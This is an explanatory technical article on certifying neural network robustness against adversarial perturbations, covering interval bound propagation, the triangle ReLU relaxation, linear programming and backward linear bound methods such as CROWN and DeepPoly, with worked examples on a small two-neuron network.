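# Certifying neural network robustness with convex relaxations and linear bounds, and measuring robustness by degree

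## What a robustness certificate proves

Robustness certification, a branch of neural network verification, aims to prove that small changes to an input, such as slightly altered pixels in a photograph, cannot change the class that a network assigns to it. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate. Unlike a test, it covers every change up to a stated size, including changes that nobody has thought to try. Most practical methods replace the network with simpler functions that bound it from above and below, and then reason about the bounds. These methods are fast, but they often fail to certify inputs that are robust.

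Research on robustness grew out of a weakness in neural networks that Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues found independently around 2013. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that looks ordinary to a person but that someone has altered just enough to make the network misclassify it. Researchers then proposed many defences. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), most were shown to stop the known attacks, but a stronger or better-tuned attack later weakened them. A proof offers a way out of that cycle, at least for the inputs it covers.

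A certificate proves robustness rather than correctness because robustness can be defined mathematically, as the requirement that a network's answer not change when the pixels barely change. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat in an image, which is why we train a network to do it.

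### Networks, perturbation balls and margins

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants. Every layer except the last then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each coordinate. The usual choice in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each coordinate of a layer is a neuron, and the number that enters its ReLU is its pre-activation. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

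Reading the weights rarely reveals what such a network computes. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two networks of the same shape, with three ReLUs each. One returns the larger of its two inputs. The other has less tidy weights and returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These outputs are close to the larger input, but no obvious rule explains the difference.

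A change to an input counts as "small" if it moves the input by at most a chosen distance ε. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original. Distance is usually measured with the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each coordinate change by up to ε independently of the others. For an input with two coordinates, this ball is a square. The ℓ2 norm (Euclidean distance) gives a disk, and the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) gives a diamond.

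The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classification is correct as long as the margin is positive. Verification is therefore an optimisation problem of finding the smallest margin in the perturbation ball. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, state this problem for one rival class at a time. If the minimum is positive, the input is robust at ε, and a proof that it is positive is a certificate. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is an adversarial example.

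### A small network, solved exactly

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show the whole problem. Let

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2,

h1 = ReLU(z1), h2 = ReLU(z2),

margin = 2.5 − h1 − h2.

We can read this as a two-class classifier in which the correct class always scores 2.5 and the other scores h1 + h2. At the nominal input (0, 0), the margin is 2.5. The perturbation ball contains every input with x1 and x2 each between −ε and ε.

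The margin is smallest where h1 + h2 is largest. Each ReLU either passes its pre-activation through or outputs zero, so there are four cases:

| z1 | z2 | h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 |
| positive | not positive | x1 + x2 |
| not positive | positive | x1 − x2 |
| not positive | not positive | 0 |

None of the four expressions can exceed 2ε when |x1| and |x2| are at most ε. The input (ε, 0) reaches 2ε because h1 = h2 = ε there, so the true minimum margin is 2.5 − 2ε. At ε = 1 the minimum is 0.5, so the original input is robust. At ε = 1.25 it is zero, and the two classes tie at the input (1.25, 0). Any larger ball contains an adversarial example.

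### Why exact answers are expensive

This worked because two ReLUs make only four cases. In each case the network is linear, and linear programming (the standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints) finds the minimum quickly. But n ReLUs make up to 2ⁿ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network could therefore have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Their algorithm avoids most of them by considering a ReLU's two cases separately only when it has to. They used it to prove several properties of these networks.

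They also gave a reason to expect that no algorithm can always get round them. Finding an input that meets given linear conditions on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete: a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input, 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes

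y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. Add up the outputs of all the clauses, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the choice satisfies every one of them. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the network can reach that sum could quickly solve 3-SAT.

The original proof had gaps, notably in how it made real-valued inputs behave like zeros and ones. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired them and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is capped, but this is little help for networks with many thousands of them. Having few inputs does not help much either. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces.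 Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, proved that checking these pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

Even a rough answer can be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest class-changing perturbation in the ℓ1 norm to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

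All of these results concern the worst case. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, under a standard complexity assumption, that the problem stays hard when random noise is added to every weight, so the hardness does not depend on weights that happen to line up perfectly. Soltanalian is explicit that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The theory rules out a method that is exact and fast on every network, but still allows methods that do well on the networks people train.

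### Three verdicts

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and an ε and tries to determine whether the input is robust. It returns one of three verdicts. "Certified" means it has proved that the margin is positive over the whole ball. "Counterexample found" means it has found an input in the ball that changes the class. "Undecided" means it has done neither, either because it ran out of time or because its lower bound on the margin was negative but it found no adversarial example. On the small network at ε = 1, a verifier that could not get its upper bound on h1 + h2 below 2.5 would have to return "undecided", even though the input is robust.

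A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "undecided" is sound. The exponential running time comes from requiring completeness, so the fast methods are sound but incomplete.

The scoring of the annual verification competition reflects these priorities. In 2026, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two tools disagreed, the one that reported a counterexample had to prove it, because a counterexample is easy to check. The organisers ran the network on the submitted input and looked at the output.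 A "certified" verdict has no such simple check, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the verifier.

Trust in a verifier is not always warranted. *SoundnessBench* (2024) built test networks with known counterexamples that attacks have trouble finding, and used them to expose bugs in three well-established verifiers. Rounding is another source of error, because proofs of soundness generally assume exact real numbers, while computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside the distances that verification had declared safe. On one network for handwritten digits, it found them for up to 15% of inputs when it also measured the size of the perturbation in ordinary rounded arithmetic. The paper's remedy is to round every bound outward, in the safe direction.

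Outward rounding protects a proof about the network defined in real-number arithmetic, but the network that runs on a given machine is a slightly different function. Even the order of additions can change the result. In double precision with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit such differences to change behaviour on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. This attack requires a malicious designer, so the concern is smaller for an honestly trained network, but the proof still applies only to the real-number model.

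### Robust accuracy and robust radius

To evaluate a whole network, researchers fix ε and check each input in a labeled test set. They want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within ε. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, for the reasons above, but researchers can find lower and upper bounds on it.

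Suppose that a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attacks find adversarial examples for 300 of those, and a sound verifier certifies another 400. The certified accuracy is 40%, which is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy because some uncertified images may also be robust. The empirical robust accuracy, the share of images that are classified correctly and withstand the attacks, is 60%. This is an upper bound because a stronger attack might break more images. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 40% and 60%, with 200 images undecided. A better verifier can raise the lower bound and a better attack can reduce the upper one, but with fast verifiers the gap often stays wide.

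One can also fix the input and vary ε. The critical radius of an input is the largest ε at which it has no adversarial example. For the small network at (0, 0), it is 1.25 (strictly a limit, because the classes tie at that distance). The certified radius is the largest ε at which a given verifier certifies the input, so it depends on both the verifier and the network. For a sound verifier, it never exceeds the critical radius. With a complete verifier, one could in principle approximate the critical radius by bisection, testing an ε, halving the remaining interval according to the result, and repeating. Some researchers prefer to report these radii, or the probability that a random perturbation changes the class, instead of a yes or no at one ε.

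A certified radius can be small because the network is easy to fool or because the method cannot prove a larger one. Brau and colleagues stress that being robust and being certifiable are independent properties. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, since a simple formula gives an input's exact distance to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

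### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one input. The small network has a critical radius of 1.25 at (0, 0), but at (1, 0) its margin is 0.5 and its critical radius is 0.25. High certified accuracy on test images is evidence that the network is robust on similar images, but it doesn't prove this for any of them.

A certificate also covers only one norm and one ε. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.1 stays within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, but it moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2.8, far outside an ℓ2 ball of radius 1. Some changes that people would consider minor can fall outside any small ball of this kind. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixels by a lot, and so can light vandalism on a stop sign, which Albarghouthi mentions as a known way to make a vehicle's vision system miss the sign.

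A certificate proves that the predicted class stays the same, not that it is correct. On test data the verifier can use the true label, but once the network is in use there is no label, so the verifier has to use the predicted class instead. At (2, 0), for example, the small network has h1 + h2 = 4, and the second class wins by 1.5. If that prediction is wrong, the network makes the same mistake at every input less than 0.75 away, since x1 stays above 1.25 there. The robustness radius of this wrong prediction is three times that of the correct prediction at (1, 0).

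Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, build a wider criticism on this point. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, so a certificate does not help to tell clean inputs from attacked ones. They add that an attacker who can see the certified radius knows not to search within it, and they warn that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other safeguards. Their objection applies to certificates issued for a network in use. It does not affect certified accuracy on a labelled test set, because that figure counts only inputs that the network classifies correctly.

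## Interval bounds and the triangle relaxation

The sound verifiers that need the least computation avoid the 2ⁿ cases by computing a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value. They then use these limits to derive a lower bound on the margin. The limits usually allow values that the network never produces, so this bound is often too low.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts from the box of possible inputs and computes, layer by layer, a box that contains every possible output of that layer. In the ℓ∞ norm the perturbation ball is already a box. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a box by two vectors: its centre μ, and its radius r, which holds half the width of each interval. An affine layer, with weights W and constants b, turns them into

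μ′ = Wμ + b,

r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The absolute values are there because a neuron's sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the top of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the bottom. Either way, an input with weight w and radius r adds |w|r to the sum.

The input to a neuron's ReLU therefore lies between l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′, which are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The same rule works for any other increasing activation function. The centre and radius of this output interval are then used to compute the bounds for the next layer.

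At the last layer, the simplest lower bound on the margin is the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of a rival. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by subtracting the scores first. Both scores are linear in the last hidden layer, so their difference is too, and a verifier can bound it directly. For example, if the two scores are h and h − 1, and h lies between 0 and 4, bounding them separately gives a margin of at least 0 − 3 = −3. Subtracting first shows that the margin is always 1.

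Computing interval bounds takes about as much work as running the network on two ordinary inputs, because each affine layer needs two matrix multiplications, one with W and one with |W|.

In the small network, the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (ε, ε). All four first-layer weights are 1 or −1, so z1 and z2 both have centre 0 and radius 2ε. Each ReLU output therefore lies between 0 and 2ε, so h1 + h2 ≤ 4ε and the margin is at least 2.5 − 4ε. At ε = 1 this bound is −1.5. The bound is positive only when ε is below 0.625, so the certified radius is 0.625, half the critical radius of 1.25.

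### Why intervals are loose

Every interval in that calculation was exact until the final addition. The pre-activation z1 reaches 2ε at the input (ε, ε), and z2 reaches 2ε at (ε, −ε). The error comes from adding the two maxima as if a single input could attain both, which would require x2 to be ε and −ε at once. The pairs (z1, z2) that the network can produce form a diamond with corners at (±2ε, 0) and (0, ±2ε). The intervals describe the square around that diamond, which has twice the diamond's area, and the 4ε comes from a corner of the square that no input reaches.

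This is called the dependency problem. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a toy network that steers an unmanned aircraft. The inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the steering angle is the first minus the second. The task is to prove that the steering angle never exceeds 20. Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 11 and 27 and the second between 5 and 11, so it bounds the steering angle only between 0 and 22, and the proof fails. But the difference simplifies to x + 2y, which is never more than 16. Both neurons are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and the entire error comes from treating the two neurons as independent.

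The error also compounds with depth. If each neuron in a layer has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, then |W| r is ten times r, and three such layers can multiply the radius by up to 1,000. In the real network, many positive and negative effects cancel. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, measured this error on a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. With so few inputs, they could sample the perturbation ball densely, and they found that one output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. Bounding each layer by a box gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47, roughly 600 times as wide.

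A random network is an unfavourable case for interval bounds. Developers can train a network so that its interval bounds are tight, and recent methods such as the one in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still use interval bounds for this purpose. For networks not trained this way, a verifier needs bounds that preserve more of the relationship between neurons.

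### The triangle relaxation

An interval for h doesn't show how h depends on the pre-activation z. For many neurons that dependence is simple. If the lower bound l on z is at least 0, then h = z, and if the upper bound u is at most 0, then h = 0. Only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, need an approximation.

Over the range from l to u, the graph of an unstable ReLU is a bent line. It runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed it with three linear inequalities:

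h ≥ 0,

h ≥ z,

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The first two hold because h is the larger of 0 and z. The third bounds h above by the line through the two ends of its graph. This line is 0 at z = l and has slope u/(u − l), so it reaches u at z = u. The graph bends upward, so it never rises above the line joining its ends.

The inequalities define a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is a convex relaxation of the ReLU. It is convex because it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a relaxation because it contains every pair (z, h) the ReLU can produce within the bounds, along with many it cannot. It is the smallest such set because its three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, and any convex set that contains them contains the whole triangle.

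The triangle has a base of length −l and a height of u, so its area is −lu/2. Interval bounds allow any point in a rectangle of area u(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, the triangle has an area of 2 and the rectangle has an area of 8. The triangle is thickest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows any value from 0 to −lu/(u − l), which is 1 in this example.

The triangle's area depends on both the interval's width and where zero falls within it. An interval from −0.1 to 3.9 is also 4 wide, but its triangle has an area of only 0.195 because the neuron is active over nearly all of it.

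For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the effect of ε is easy to work out. Let c be its pre-activation at the original input and s the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Then l = c − εs and u = c + εs, and the area of the triangle is

(ε²s² − c²)/2

once εs exceeds |c|. Below that point the neuron is stable and there is no triangle at all. So a larger ε does harm in two ways, by making more neurons unstable and by enlarging the triangles of those that already are. Wong and Kolter saw the effect in their random networks. Their relaxation, which is built from these triangles, followed the true set of outputs very closely at ε = 0.05 but was much looser at 0.25.

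### A linear program for the whole network

With the triangles in place, every part of the network obeys linear constraints, so finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program. Its variables are the perturbed input x′ and the values z and h of every neuron. The objective is to minimise the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival, under these constraints:

| Part of the network | Constraint |
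|---|---|
| Each input coordinate | x − ε ≤ x′ ≤ x + ε |
| Each affine layer | z = Wh + b (with x′ in place of h in the first layer) |
| Each ReLU with l ≥ 0 | h = z |
| Each ReLU with u ≤ 0 | h = 0 |
| Each unstable ReLU | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) |

The values the network computes on any input in the ball satisfy all these constraints, so the program's minimum cannot be higher than the true minimum margin. If the program's minimum is positive for every rival class, the input is certified. Unlike interval propagation, the program treats affine layers as exact equations. As Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) point out in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, nearly all relaxations do this, and they differ mainly in how they handle the ReLUs.

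For the small network, l = −2ε and u = 2ε for both neurons, so the upper side of each triangle is h ≤ z/2 + ε. Adding the two gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2ε = x1 + 2ε ≤ 3ε.

The x2 terms cancel, which they could not do in the interval calculation because it had already replaced z1 and z2 with plain numbers. The margin is at least 2.5 − 3ε:

| Method | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 1 | Radius |
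|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4ε | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Triangle program | 3ε | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Exact | 2ε | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The input is robust at ε = 1, but both methods fail to certify it. The linear program's minimum margin is −0.5, at the input (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.5. The triangle relaxation allows these values because both pairs (z, h) = (1, 1.5) lie inside their triangles. Real ReLUs would output 1 each, giving a margin of 0.5, so the program's worst case is not a counterexample.

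The remaining error comes from the gaps between the triangles and the ReLUs. In a network with one hidden layer, the bound on the margin is too low by at most the sum of each neuron's largest gap, −lu/(u − l), times the absolute value of its weight in the margin. For the small network at ε = 1, that sum is 2 and the actual error is 1. *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2021) proves a similar bound, with one term per neuron that depends on its l and u. Better pre-activation bounds would shrink the gaps, but relaxing each neuron separately has a theoretical limit, which a later section examines.

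### The cost of pre-activation bounds

Constructing the triangle for a neuron requires its lower and upper bounds, l and u. Interval arithmetic gives these exactly for the first hidden layer. In deeper layers, the bounds depend on the relaxation of the earlier layers, so the verifier has to work through the network in order, and any slack in an early layer enlarges the triangles in later ones.

Suppose the small network had another hidden layer containing a neuron with pre-activation z3 = h1 + h2 − 2.5. At ε = 1 the true range of z3 is −2.5 to −0.5, so this neuron is always off and needs no relaxation. The triangle program gives z3 an upper bound of 0.5, so the neuron has to be treated as unstable, with a triangle of area 0.625. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.5 and a triangle of area 1.875. With either bound, the program for the final margin would have to allow for positive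 outputs from this neuron, although its true output is always zero.

Ehlers used interval arithmetic to get a first set of bounds. According to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), estimating l and u this way leads to large errors in the relaxation. Computing the bounds with linear programs is more precise. For each neuron in the second hidden layer, the verifier minimises and then maximises the neuron's pre-activation subject to the constraints on the first layer. It uses the resulting bounds to build the second layer's triangles, then moves on to the third layer.

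Ehlers took this further by adding to the program the condition that a counterexample would have to satisfy, recomputing every l and u, and repeating the process with the new triangles. The resulting bounds need not hold over the whole ball, only for counterexamples, so they can be much tighter. On the small network at ε = 1, one repetition is enough to settle the matter. A counterexample (counting a tie) needs h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. The original triangles imply h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, so x1 must be at least 0.5, and therefore neither z1 nor z2 can be below −0.5. Replacing l = −2 with l = −0.5 changes the upper side of each triangle to h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. Adding the two now gives

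h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

which falls short of 2.5. No counterexample exists, and the input is certified after all.

Computing bounds this way is slow because each neuron needs two linear programs, one for l and one for u, and every repetition must solve them all again. A network with 10,000 neurons would require about 20,000 programs for a single image, which would take more than two days on one processor at ten seconds each. The programs also grow with depth, because each includes all the layers before it. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another's bounds, so a verifier can at least solve their programs in parallel.

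Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, did this on a cluster of 1,000 machines. Their experiments, which also included exact verification, took more than 22 years of processor time, yet they computed certified radii for only ten images from each of two standard image datasets. To reduce computation, they also tried using a fast approximate method for the pre-activation bounds and the solver only for the final margin programs. This still requires one linear program per rival class for every image, each with about as many variables as the network has neurons. Wong and Kolter considered even this impractical with standard solvers, and looked for a way to bound the program's optimal value without solving it.

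## Passing linear bounds backward through the network

The triangle program needs a solver because each unstable neuron has two lines below it, and the best way to combine them depends on the whole network. Linear bound propagation needs no solver because it uses only one line below each neuron and one above it. The verifier substitutes these lines into the margin, one layer at a time, until it has a lower bound that is a linear function of the input. A short formula then gives the minimum of that function over the perturbation ball.

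Several groups developed this method of passing linear bounds backward within about two years. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* introduced a version called Fast-Lin, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) generalised as CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) presented DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. It comes from abstract interpretation, which proves facts about a program by running it on sets of values. Wong and Kolter reached the same computation through the theory of linear programming. For ReLU networks, the versions differ mainly in the line they use as a lower bound on each neuron's output.

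### The backward pass

Subtracting a rival's score from the correct class's score gives the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer, a·h + d. The vector a has one coefficient per neuron, and d is a constant. Each unstable neuron satisfies

αz ≤ h ≤ s(z − l), with s = u/(u − l).

The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line replaces the triangle's two lower sides and passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1.

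To bound the margin from below, the verifier replaces each term a_j h_j with a linear expression in z_j that is never larger. If a_j is positive, decreasing h_j lowers the term, so the verifier uses the lower line and gets a_j α_j z_j. If a_j is negative, increasing h_j lowers the term, so it uses the upper line and gets a_j s_j (z_j − l_j). For a stable neuron, the slope is 1 if it is always active and 0 if it is always off.

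The bound is now linear in the pre-activations z of that layer. Since z = Wh + b, where h is the output of the layer before, one more substitution makes it linear in the previous layer. Altogether, one step changes a and d into

a′ = (a ⊙ λ)W,

d′ = d + (a ⊙ λ)·b − Σ a_j s_j l_j.

Here λ holds the chosen slopes, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and the sum runs over the unstable neurons with negative coefficients. Repeating this step back to the input gives a bound a·x + d that holds for every x in the ball.

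The last step is to minimise this bound over the ball. For an ℓ∞ ball, the worst input moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient, so the minimum is a·x₀ + d − ε‖a‖₁, where x₀ is the original input and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. For an ℓp ball, the dual norm ‖a‖q replaces ‖a‖₁, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. For an ℓ1 ball, the dual norm is the largest absolute coefficient, because the worst input puts the whole change of ε on that coefficient's coordinate.

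In the small network, the margin is 2.5 − h1 − h2. Both coefficients are negative, so both neurons get their upper line, h ≤ z/2 + ε:

margin ≥ 2.5 − (z1 + z2)/2 − 2ε = 2.5 − x1 − 2ε ≥ 2.5 − 3ε.

This bound equals the triangle program's and gives the same certified radius, 0.833. The choice of α makes no difference here because the calculation never uses a lower line.

Singh and colleagues allow only one lower line per neuron, rather than both lower sides of the triangle, to keep the number of bounds at one. If they kept both sides, each neuron with a positive coefficient would have two possible substitutions, so p such neurons would produce 2^p different bounds.

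### The full algorithm and its cost

The lines depend on the pre-activation bounds l and u. The verifier can get these from the same procedure, because a pre-activation is also a linear function of the layer before it. It therefore works through the hidden layers in order, running a backward pass from every neuron, and bounds the margin last:

```
lower_bound(a, d, k):      # a lower bound on a·h(k) + d over the ball
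    for i = k, k−1, ..., 1:
        for each neuron j in layer i:
            if l_j ≥ 0:        slope = 1
            else if u_j ≤ 0:   slope = 0
            else if a_j ≥ 0:   slope = α_j
            else:
                slope = u_j / (u_j − l_j)
                d = d − a_j · slope · l_j
            a_j = a_j · slope
        d = d + a · b(i)
        a = a · W(i)
    return a · x0 + d − ε · dual_norm(a)

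certify:
    for each hidden layer i = 1, 2, ..., K:
        for each neuron j, with weights w and constant c:
            l_j =  lower_bound( w,  c, i−1)
            u_j = −lower_bound(−w, −c, i−1)
    for each rival class, with margin a·h(K) + d:
        if lower_bound(a, d, K) ≤ 0: return "undecided"
    return "certified"
```

For the first hidden layer, the loop in `lower_bound` has nothing to do, and the formula gives the exact interval.

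Passing one vector of coefficients through a layer of n neurons takes about n² multiplications. A network with m such layers has mn neurons, and each needs a pass through up to m layers, so the total is on the order of m²n³, as Zhang and colleagues calculate. Running the network on one input takes about mn² multiplications, so the full computation is roughly as much work as running the network once for every neuron it contains. That is far more than computing interval bounds takes, but all of it is matrix multiplication, and the passes for a whole layer can run in parallel.

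Most of the computation goes into the pre-activation bounds. A verifier can save time by using interval bounds for the hidden layers and running the backward pass only for the margin, but this makes the lines looser. Singh and colleagues describe a compromise in which the substitution stops a few layers back and uses the numerical bounds stored there. Finding a certified radius by bisection requires repeating the whole computation for every ε tried.

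The procedure as written assumes exact arithmetic. Fast-Lin had no protection against rounding errors. DeepPoly guards against them by replacing each coefficient with a tiny interval and rounding its ends outward.

### Choosing the lower line

Any α from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, because αz is then at most the ReLU's output, which is 0 when z is negative and z when z is positive. Slopes outside this range fail for either negative or positive z. The verifier can therefore choose a different slope within the range for every neuron, and a bad choice can only loosen the bound.

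Fast-Lin sets α = s, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. The slope is then the same whatever the sign of the coefficient, so one matrix of coefficients works for both upper and lower bounds. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ, which instead pushes a set of possible values forward through the network as a zonotope, a shape whose opposite sides are parallel. Its bounds are as precise as Fast-Lin's on fully connected ReLU networks.

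CROWN and DeepPoly choose whichever of 0 and 1 puts the lower line closer to the ReLU. Between l and u, the area between the line αz and the ReLU is

(1 − α)u²/2 + αl²/2.

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at an endpoint, α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 if u is smaller. Setting α = 1 makes sense for a neuron that is active over most of its range, since h = z is then nearly right.

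But the smallest area does not always give the best bound. Suppose the small network had to prove that h1 + h2 + 0.5 is positive at ε = 1. Both coefficients are now positive, so both neurons get their lower line. With the same slope for both,

h1 + h2 + 0.5 ≥ α(z1 + z2) + 0.5 = 2αx1 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5 − 2α.

Slope 0 gives 0.5, which is the true minimum. Fast-Lin's slope of 1/2 gives −0.5, and slope 1 gives −1.5. Plain intervals also give 0.5, because they use h ≥ 0 directly, so linear bounds with a poor slope can be looser than intervals, which take much less computation. Since l = −2 and u = 2, the two areas are equal, and the published rules break the tie differently. DeepPoly's rule gives slope 0, so certification succeeds, while CROWN's gives slope 1, so it fails. If both pre-activations were 0.1 higher, both rules would give slope 1 and a bound of −1.3, although the true minimum would still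 be 0.5.

Slope 0 is not always best either. Suppose the network also subtracts x1 from the result, through a connection that skips the hidden layer. The quantity is then h1 + h2 − x1 + 0.5, and its bound is (2α − 1)x1 + 0.5, which is highest at α = 1/2:

| Slope α | Rules that choose it here | Bound on h1 + h2 + 0.5 | Bound on h1 + h2 − x1 + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | DeepPoly | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1/2 | Fast-Lin, DeepZ | −0.5 | 0.5 |
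| 1 | CROWN | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Plain intervals | – | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| True minimum | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The neurons are identical in both problems, with the same l and u. The best slope depends on how the rest of the network uses their outputs, so no rule based only on l and u can always find it.

### The same bound from linear programming

Every linear program that minimises one quantity has a dual program that maximises another. Any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints, even if it isn't optimal, gives a lower bound on the original program's minimum. A verifier that can construct such a solution therefore has a sound bound without solving either program.

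Wong and Kolter derived the dual of the triangle program and showed that it has the form of a network run backward. The computation starts from the margin's coefficients with their signs reversed and multiplies by the transposed weights at each layer. When a value ν̂ reaches an unstable neuron, the neuron passes on

ν = s[ν̂]₊ − α[ν̂]₋,

where [ν̂]₊ is ν̂ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, [ν̂]₋ is −ν̂ if ν̂ is negative and 0 otherwise, and α can be anything from 0 to 1. The resulting lower bound on the margin is

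J = −Σ ν·b − x₀·ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ l[ν]₊.

The first sum runs over the layers, the last one over the unstable neurons, and ν̂₁ is the vector that arrives at the input.

This is the backward pass with a = −ν̂. A negative coefficient corresponds to a positive ν̂ and is multiplied by the upper line's slope s, while a positive coefficient is multiplied by α. The last sum comes from the upper lines' constants, and ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the dual-norm term.

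The dual's best value equals the triangle program's minimum, so with the best slopes the backward pass is as tight as the triangle program built from the same l and u. Other slopes may give a looser bound.

Wong and Kolter fixed α = s rather than searching for the best slopes. This makes the whole pass linear and gives the same procedure as Fast-Lin for the hidden-layer bounds. To see how much the fixed slopes loosened the bound, they also solved the linear programs for a digit classifier. The two bounds were extremely close on a network trained to make the bound high, but further apart on networks with random weights or ordinary training.

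### Optimising the slopes

*Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes CROWN and DeepPoly as fast but loose, with bounds that more running time cannot improve. Optimising the slopes can tighten the bounds when extra time is available. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) start from slopes chosen by a quick rule and compute the gradient of the final bound with respect to each slope α. They move each slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, clip it to the range from 0 to 1, and repeat. This method, now known as α-CROWN, can stop after any step because every set of slopes along the way gives a valid bound.

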